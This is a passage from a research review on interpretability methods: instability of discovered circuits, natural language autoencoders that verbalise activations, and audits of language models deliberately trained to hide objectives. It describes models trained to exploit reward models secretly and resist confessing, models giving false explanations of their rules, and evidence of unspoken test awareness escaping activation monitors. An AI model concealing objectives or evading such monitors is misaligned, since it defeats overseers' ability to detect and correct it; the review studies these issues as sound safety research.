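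$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2%, out of a maximum of about 89% for the nine statements that occurred. The two most common statements gave contradictory accounts of the same model. One, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the other, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Much of this conflict is between large and small circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, almost certainly the one about early layers, judging by the counts. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the network's connections, and few analysts would present it as an explanation. Mahale recognised the problem and repeated the analysis, comparing only circuits of equal size. The random circuits in the table are randomly drawn sets of edges, matched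 in size to the real circuits.

| Comparison | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together, statement covers layers and size | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal sizes, statement covers layers and size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal sizes, statement covers layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Removing size from the statement and holding it fixed still left 27.1%, above the 20% threshold that Mahale had set in advance for a serious problem. Discovered circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size, so the search does find something. The first row reverses this order because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP, so it always produces the same statement.

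The 27% figure averages very different cases. About 89% of the equal-sized pairs were either two circuits of 10 edges, which disagreed on layers or size 45% of the time, or two circuits of 10,000 edges, which never disagreed. For circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, the range in which analysts would usually look, the rate of disagreement was between 34% and 58%, so disagreement is probably more common in practice than the 27% average.

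Agreeing on any one setting would not prevent most of the flips. Fixing the measure used to judge the circuit helped most, reducing the overall flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. The random sample of prompts made almost no difference. This contrasts with the bootstrap results, but may only mean that the other choices mattered much more.

Mahale's figures depend on treating all the combinations as equally defensible. Each option has a published precedent, but Miller and colleagues argued that different ablations can define different tasks. If so, two conflicting statements may both be correct answers to different questions, though that would not help the regulator, who receives only the statements. The surviving combinations are also unevenly distributed across measures, with comprehensiveness accounting for 52% of them and the logit difference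 for 17%.

### A rule for filing evidence

Mahale proposes that a provider list every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider would run all the combinations and find $\pi^*$, the share that gives the most common statement. With a tolerance of $\alpha$, the evidence is fit to file if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

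A tolerance of 20% would require 80% of the combinations to agree. In Mahale's experiment, agreement ($\pi^*$) was only 41.1%. For a simpler statement with two possible versions, meant for a person affected by a decision, agreement was 72.9%, which would also fall short.

The rule spares regulators from deciding which settings are right. But it measures only agreement, so a provider could raise its score by listing fewer settings or making the statement vaguer. "The model uses attention heads" would reach 100% but give the regulator no useful information, much like a heat map that never changes. The rule therefore needs a separate test of whether the statement is true and informative.

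The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale leaves open whether the result holds for larger models. When the paper appeared in August 2026, a plan to repeat the study on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters had been published, but there were no results.

### Different circuits for one computation

Two circuits can contain different edges and still describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a sequence of words such as A B C D appears early in the prompt and the model must complete a later A B C with D. The rule was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data or from a mixture of them. With three samples for each model and condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

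In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, and two samples from the same band gave 0.39. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the search, not from the model copying rare and common words in different ways. Makou and colleagues then added the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on words from other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band where the search had found the edges. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

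They also had to show that their tests could detect two mechanisms when a model had them. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for these two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

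Another test by Makou and colleagues is less convincing. They replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band, and in the four larger models the output followed the substituted value at least 94% of the time. They report the result for the layer where the replacement worked best, which was near the end of every model. By then, the residual stream may already hold the answer, in which case replacing it would change the output however the model had computed the answer.

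Mahale rejects the idea that the conflicting circuits are versions of one mechanism, on the grounds that they behave differently. Both studies check whether two circuits get the same prompts right. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two accurate circuits will agree most of the time whatever they do inside. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. If each circuit is right on 92% of prompts, unrelated errors already give an agreement of $0.92^2 + 0.08^2$, or about 85%, and a kappa of 0.

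| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mahale, all circuits | 60% | 0.015 |
| Makou and colleagues, same band | 78–93% over all pairs | near 0 |
| Makou and colleagues, different bands | 78–93% over all pairs | 0.15–0.27 |

The agreement figures of 78% to 93% for Makou and colleagues leave out the smallest model, which often failed the task. Most of the gap between these figures and Mahale's 60% reflects the accuracy of the circuits. After correction for chance agreement, pairs from the same band have a kappa close to Mahale's. From similar values, Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, while Makou and colleagues conclude that errors vary from one search to the next.

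Kappa can't distinguish between these readings, because it only measures whether two circuits fail on the same prompts. Two circuits with the same core mechanism, each missing a few different minor edges, could fail on different prompts and have a kappa of 0. High raw agreement is no better evidence for a single mechanism, since two circuits with different mechanisms will agree whenever both are right.

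The circuits in the two studies also differ in quality. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed for their main results, and in the four larger models every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% accuracy at the smallest sizes, about the same as guessing between two names, to 95% at the largest. A third of them had only 10 edges. When circuits barely do the task, low functional agreement between them is weak evidence of how many mechanisms the model has.

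Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative, and the results depend on what changed between the prompts. Makou and colleagues found that circuits transferred well when they changed how common the words were, and again when they repeated the test on a smaller scale with subject–verb agreement. Rai and colleagues found many failures to transfer when they changed the number of people in a sentence or the position of an object in a list. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, but the model may need different steps to find the eighth object in a list than to find the first.

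Mahale's concern about filings would remain even if all the circuits came from one mechanism. A claim that a behaviour depends on the early layers is about location, and one search cannot support it if equally good circuits can lie in different places. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. This removes much of the noise between samples, but neither study tested whether it would lead analysts who chose different settings to similar circuits.

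## Explanations written in words

Mahale had to write a program that turned each circuit into a statement a regulator could read. Some newer methods have a language model describe an activation directly in English. Readers may find such descriptions plausible whether or not they are true, so researchers need a way to check them.

One approach is to train a model to write explanations using cases with known answers. An activation oracle, for example, answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Researchers can only train it on facts they know how to label from the prompt, so its answers about anything else are extrapolations. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no labels.

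### From an activation to text and back

The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation $h$ takes the place of that token's usual vector. The verbalizer then writes a text $z$ of four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a learned linear transformation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$. With $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimises

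$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't flow back through sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reconstructor's accuracy as its reward. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

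where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of what guessing the average would give.

Training from plain copies of the model fails because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word's vector, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that broke off at random points and asked for the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This step alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs without it, some texts turned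 into garble even as the FVE rose. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it learned from the summaries. The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable English, which comes from the summaries and the penalty. Claude wrote the summaries by guessing from the text, without seeing the activations.

Nobody can check the text directly, so Anthropic instead tests whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. The reconstructor receives only the text, so if it recovers what distinguishes one activation from another, the text must contain that information. A text about cooking would not help it rebuild an activation from a passage on Korean history. Successful reconstruction is therefore good evidence that the text as a whole carries information about the activation, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is true.

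### How a false description can score well

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that the check cannot establish faithfulness. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training scores a text only by the vector that the reconstructor makes from it.
2. Two texts that lead to the same vector therefore get the same score, whatever they mean.
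3. A text can identify an activation without describing its role in the computation. "The Lone Star State" picks out Texas, but a reader learns nothing about why a model represented Texas while answering a question about Dallas.
4. A claim about the activation's role earns credit only for moving the vector closer to the target, so a false claim that moves it equally close scores just as well.
5. A good score therefore supports the text as a way of identifying the activation, but not its account of what the activation does.

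Suppose a text states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to reproduce the vector. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not increase the reconstruction error, and replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would increase the error only as much as the new wording shifts the reconstructed vector.

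The first two steps restate the objective. The fourth depends on how the reconstructor behaves. It starts as a language model that understands English, so words about social class would normally move its output in a different direction from words about bad news. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that single words can matter. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text for the rhyming couplet, with matching changes elsewhere, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the word picks out a state. The evidence about what that state does came from changing the model's activation and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score.

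Step four does not rule out the extreme case of a private code. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could settle on meanings that no reader shares, such as gibberish that the reconstructor has learned to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording probably carries little hidden information. But these rewrites preserve content, so they would miss a code in which the name of one king consistently stood for another king.

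They also deleted claims about the source text one at a time. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak test of individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think that it rewards closeness to the topic, and that true claims do better only because they are usually closer. They also point out that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although a score that favoured truth should have reduced it.

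### Testing single claims

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one publicly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to compare written accounts with the real activation. The correct account was a closer match than accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it was a closer match than a fluent copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from chance (50%).

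A human monitor would be in a worse position than this judge, because a person has no activation to compare the account with. Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own texts were true, but they often contain false details. If a claim was already false before it was altered, there was no reason to expect the original text to score higher than the altered one. The low figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims, although monitors would have to work with these same texts.

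Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one by one in an autoencoder for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The score $\tilde r$ measures how similar the rebuilt activation is to the real one, on a scale where 0 is the similarity to unrelated activations and 1 is a perfect match. The test changes one claim $c$ in the text $z$ to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measures the drop:

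$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

If the score drops by more than a threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim. The texts scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims produced a drop of more than 0.05, and only 4.2% produced a drop of more than 0.02. The scores stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that they depend on the general topic.

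In a control, the test detected only 28% of the topics that the activation was known to encode. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, correcting for the misses would raise the 2.1% to about 7.5%, still a small minority. Probes recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts, so much of the detail may not be in the activation, and the verbalizer probably made up many of the specifics.

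Dingeto also trained small models on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, made by filling slots in a template so that the truth was known exactly. The autoencoders for these models filled in every slot confidently and scored 0.71 to 0.86, but the accuracy of their text depended heavily on what the activation contained.

| What the activation held about a slot | How often the text was right |
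|---|---|
| A probe could read the value fully | 44–96%, depending on the run |
| A probe could read it partly | 15–26% |
| The model had not yet read that part of the text | No better than chance |

In the marketplace scenes, probes, which are simple classifiers, read the partly available values correctly 55% to 72% of the time, recovering much more from the activations than the verbalizer's text conveyed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies similar gaps in activation oracles, trained probes to identify which of five secret words a model had learned to conceal. They did so very accurately, even in some settings where the model's own output scores did not rank the word highly. But each word had its own fine-tuned models, so the probes may have detected other traces of that training.

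Private codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard runs. For example, a verbalizer might write "coin" whenever the story contains a key, and the reconstructor might learn to rebuild the activation for a key from "coin". Changing "coin" to another word would then damage the reconstruction, so the score would depend on the word even though the story has no coin. Dingeto found such cases by looking for false claims that affected the score, and confirmed them with a second reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's texts. With the new reconstructor, the share of claims the score depended on in the slots with codes fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected the score. This check would be harder on a large model because nobody has descriptions of its activations that are known to be true, with which to train an independent reconstructor.

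When the verbalizer was rewarded directly for claims that the score depends on, it learned to raise its reward by merging and repackaging sentences, but its results on the claim-by-claim test did not improve. Dingeto instead changed the model under study, adding small linear classifiers during training that push it to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. In the artificial setting, explanations from new verbalizers then gave those facts correctly almost every time, without codes. On Pythia-160M, a pretrained model, probes could read the chosen content reliably, but the verbalizer's explanations gave it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

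The extra classifiers also let developers check a text against a probe. When Dingeto edited false texts to raise their reconstruction scores, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for the falsehoods. A probe still separated true from false claims with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.51 without the extra training. Developers have to train the model for this check, and it covers only facts they chose in advance.

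### What longer training improves

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* whether the texts become more useful to someone investigating a model. They trained autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and built tests around questions an auditor might have. In one test, they gave the model 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right answer on the first 30 and a wrong answer on the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether Qwen's answer changed. Another model then had to tell, from the verbalizer's text alone, whether the square had influenced Qwen.

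Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the remaining 400 steps, the scores diverged, even though reconstruction kept improving.

| What the text should reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|
| A plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen answered without written working | Fell |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |
| Whether a misleading mark influenced the answer | Flat |
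| The age of a blog's author | Flat |
| A secret word that Qwen had learned to conceal | Rose for most of training |
| A concept that researchers had added to the activations | Rose for most of training |

A better reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether the texts help an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the declines occur because the texts are limited in length, and information that helps rebuild the activation displaces details that matter more to people. The flat scores may occur because the activations don't contain the relevant information. Whether a mark influenced an answer depends on what Qwen would have done without the mark, and one activation may not be enough to determine that.

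They tried training the verbalizer on activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a weighted combination of activations from earlier in the text. After the usual 500 steps, they also trained it for 50 more with an added reward, for which a language model checked its claims against the source text and scored true ones up and false ones down. These extra steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except for detecting added concepts. When they used the added reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is seldom false.

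The factual reward only covers claims that can be checked against the source text. A verbalizer might learn to describe the text correctly, which would make its explanations look more trustworthy, while still making just as many errors about the model's reasoning.

### What the verbalizer already knows

The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can add facts from its own knowledge. One explanation, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Anyone can catch that error by reading the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that a verbalizer might infer things the activation does not encode and describe them as if they were there.

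A test on a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to separate what the model was representing from what the verbalizer already knew. Researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those biases secretly. The verbalizer's texts sometimes named the fictional study, even though the texts used to train the verbalizer never mentioned it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights also held information about the study. The source of the name may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but a name supplied by the verbalizer's weights would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

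One way to test for this is to give the verbalizer an activation containing information it could not have learned in training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and verbalizers trained only for the original models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, the descriptions contained the secret word, which must have come from the activations because the verbalizer was never trained on the secret.

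Blasi Núñez and colleagues also checked whether the text follows the activation or just the verbalizer's word associations. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They did the same arithmetic on activations for about 30,000 analogies in four models. Measured at the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the texts contained the fourth word of the analogy, and almost none contained the subtracted word. A verbalizer might reach "queen" from "woman" by association, so they looked separately at analogies where the activation for the third word alone (here "woman") never led to the fourth. The texts still named the fourth word 77% to 82% of the time. In the smaller models, this independence from word association weakened at later positions in the prompt. These results are good evidence that the texts track the activation when the content is a single word, but they don't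 test claims about plans or motives.

A further control compares the text with what a reader could infer without the activations. Bazzani and Mossing found, for example, that Qwen guessed the native language of an essay's author more accurately from the verbalizer's texts than from the essay itself, under nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did from either source, so the essay contained cues that a stronger model could use. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

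### Suspicion that a model does not write down

The claims that matter most for safety are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They generated descriptions of 50 activations per transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its own output. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, they counted only two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it.

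Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they object that this state need not be a belief. A representation of stilted wording or benchmark formatting could respond to the same changes in the same way. They propose testing such claims with the editing method from the rhyming example. If changing a clause doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score gives that clause no support. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

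A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, raises the same problem. Training rewards reasoning that leads to good answers, much as it rewards a verbalizer for texts that lead to good reconstructions. Neither reward requires a true account of the process. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and others in which a hint in the prompt changed the answer but never appeared in the reasoning. Still, the model reads its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning can influence the result, whereas a verbalizer's text is written afterwards and plays no part in the computation it describes.

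Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December statement of the Anthropic team's plans, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason to develop monitors that read activations. Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

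The verbalizer's missed signals and heavy use of compute support that caution. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than that suspicion appeared in the verbalizer's texts. Sampling explains part of the gap, since the 50 sampled activations came from responses thousands of tokens long. But the suspicion was absent even from the texts for tokens right beside the place where Claude wrote it. Describing every token would therefore close only part of the gap, and it is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens because the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for each activation.

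## Prediction on new cases and tests with known answers

A written description of an activation can fit that activation and still lead to wrong predictions about what the model will do. Circuits and feature dictionaries carry the same risk, because researchers choose explanations that fit the cases they have. A harder test is to use an explanation to predict what happens in cases that were not used to build it, and then check those predictions.

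### Claims that could turn out false

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models alongside benchmark scores, but only if its claims meet scientific standards. A claim must be falsifiable by a targeted experiment. Repeated analyses must find the same mechanism, and the claim must predict what will happen under conditions nobody has examined yet.

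Their main example is translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" might respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is using profession to predict gender, which is a bias. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing a sentence about a female doctor, which should activate the neuron only if the neuron responds to doctors. Repeating the analysis on sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish them.

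Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets them all.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model predicts from a layer of concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the prediction changes as expected. But the concepts transfer poorly to other tasks, and sometimes even to other datasets.

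These ratings are judgements, and falsifiability applies to claims more than to methods. Attention maps are rated "no" because papers often present them without a testable claim. But Jain and Wallace tested a claim based on one, that a model called a review negative because it attended to "waste", and the result went against it.

Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility because their features depend on their training data. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature, associated with declining a request, that Kissane and colleagues studied. Researchers had identified it from activations on chat-formatted data, and it failed to generalise to the same model's activations on ordinary web text. Calling it the model's refusal feature implied that it would work on all text, which was wrong. The narrower claim that it marks refusals in chats still stands, but it is much less useful to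 an engineer who wants to control refusal everywhere.

### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to claims that go beyond their evidence. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of evidence, and their running example is also refusal.

| Evidence | Example | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
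|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work against new ways of evading refusal |
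| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change works on other requests |

Let $h$ be the activation and $y$ the model's response. Observation compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$. Intervention compares $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$, where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to $\tilde h$. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose an earlier layer detects the word "bomb", passes that information to the layer under study, and also triggers refusal by another route. The activations of the layer under study then predict refusal well, but replacing them does not change the response.

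An experimenter can try to test a counterfactual in a network by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed, but the result depends on what else stays fixed. For example, the measured effect of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small depends on whether later heads can change their output in response. Joshi and colleagues therefore require a model of which variables stay fixed, and they leave open when activation patching amounts to a counterfactual test.

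One of their examples of an overstated claim concerns steering, which adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations. Suppose this makes a model refuse more often, and the researchers report that the model has a refusal variable. Their experiment shows that $v$ can control refusal, but the report also implies that the model itself uses $v$ when it decides to refuse. However, $v$ may mix refusal with other concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the added vector may change refusal through a mechanism the model never uses without steering. Evidence for the stronger claim would include showing that $v$ works on other kinds of text and has little effect on behavior other than refusal.

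Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods can support. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the evidence each method can provide with the strength of the wording. The wording was stronger than that evidence in 53.5% of the claims, and abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. The study ignored hedges and counted words like "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. Reclassifying the claims that depended entirely on such conventions lowered the figure to 47%. Agreement among seven language models on how strong each claim was reached only 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The study measures how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings are right.

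### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

A prediction can be checked more thoroughly if the researcher knows the right answer. Compiled transformers provide one, but most of their weights are zero and their features never overlap, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train networks to contain a circuit of their choosing:

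1. Take a circuit with a known algorithm, usually a compiled program, and a new transformer with more attention heads than the circuit needs.
2. Assign each part of the circuit to a head or MLP in the same layer of the transformer. The remaining heads have no role.
3. Train the transformer to give the right answers, and also to match the circuit's answers when the same interchange intervention is made in both.
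4. During the same training, swap the activations of parts with no role, and penalise any departure from the right answer.

With $A$ for the algorithm, $N$ for the network, $b$ and $s$ for the base and source inputs, and $\ell$ for a measure of error, steps 3 and 4 add these terms to the usual training loss:

$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\big(A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b),\, N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big) \;+\; w \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\, N_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b)\big)$$

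$H$ is the part assigned to variable $V$, $U$ is a part with no role, $y_b$ is the right answer, and $w$ sets the weight of the second term. Gupta and colleagues added this term. Without it, the networks matched the circuit on every swap, but parts outside the circuit still influenced the answer.

The collection has 86 networks, one of which contains a simplified indirect object circuit. ACDC, which tests edges by patching them, was the best method at recovering the true edges on the 16 networks used in the main comparison. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can mask, although an earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand was inconclusive about which was better. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly.

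Gupta and colleagues suspect that EAP failed because training to perfect scores had left the networks with very small gradients. If so, planting a circuit can make it harder for some methods to find. On the ordinary pretrained models in the MIB benchmark, plain EAP did about as well as EAP-IG, though MIB scores behaviour and cannot check edges against a known circuit. Even the planted circuit is the correct answer only under certain ablations, since parts outside it affected the networks' answers under zero ablation. The networks with planted circuits are also tiny, and each performs a single task.

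### Finding hidden behaviour in language models

In larger models, researchers can plant a behaviour instead of a circuit. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Inspecting sparse autoencoder features helped, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues recount in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), but it was one of several techniques. A single exercise with four teams can't show how much the features added, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the objective.

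In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator that can repeat the game. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and others from documents that describe it. Each was then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

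With chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools did not use the model's internals. In one, a helper model wrote many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0%. In another, the target wrote the user's messages instead of its own (53.2%), and in a third, the target continued answers that the helper had begun (51.6%).

Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. They did raise success from 1 run in 16 to 8 on a model that opposes AI regulation, by surfacing features about AI regulation, but two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs on that model.

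A tool may also find evidence that the investigator doesn't use. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable investigator than Haiku might have done better, so the results depend on both the tool and the investigator.

Prompting can work because a model's own words reveal the answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten input fields. In one scenario, whether the model violates a policy might depend on the level of oversight and whether logging is on. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third to explain a false one, and a third learned no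 explanation.

An investigator received ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. A second model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
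| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a gradient-based attribution) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for decision trees that fit | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model answers truthfully, asking it works best. Otherwise, gradient-based attribution adds about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools add nothing reliable. The tree search in the last row uses no information from inside the model, yet it came within three points of the best internal tool in the first column and matched it in the third. It does have an advantage, since it is given the form of the rule.

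Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the autoencoder-based and other non-gradient scores. Some of these non-gradient scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, regardless of how the model used it.

### Planted and natural behaviour

A method that succeeds on a planted behaviour may not succeed on behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces throughout a model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters by giving small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted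 the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often.

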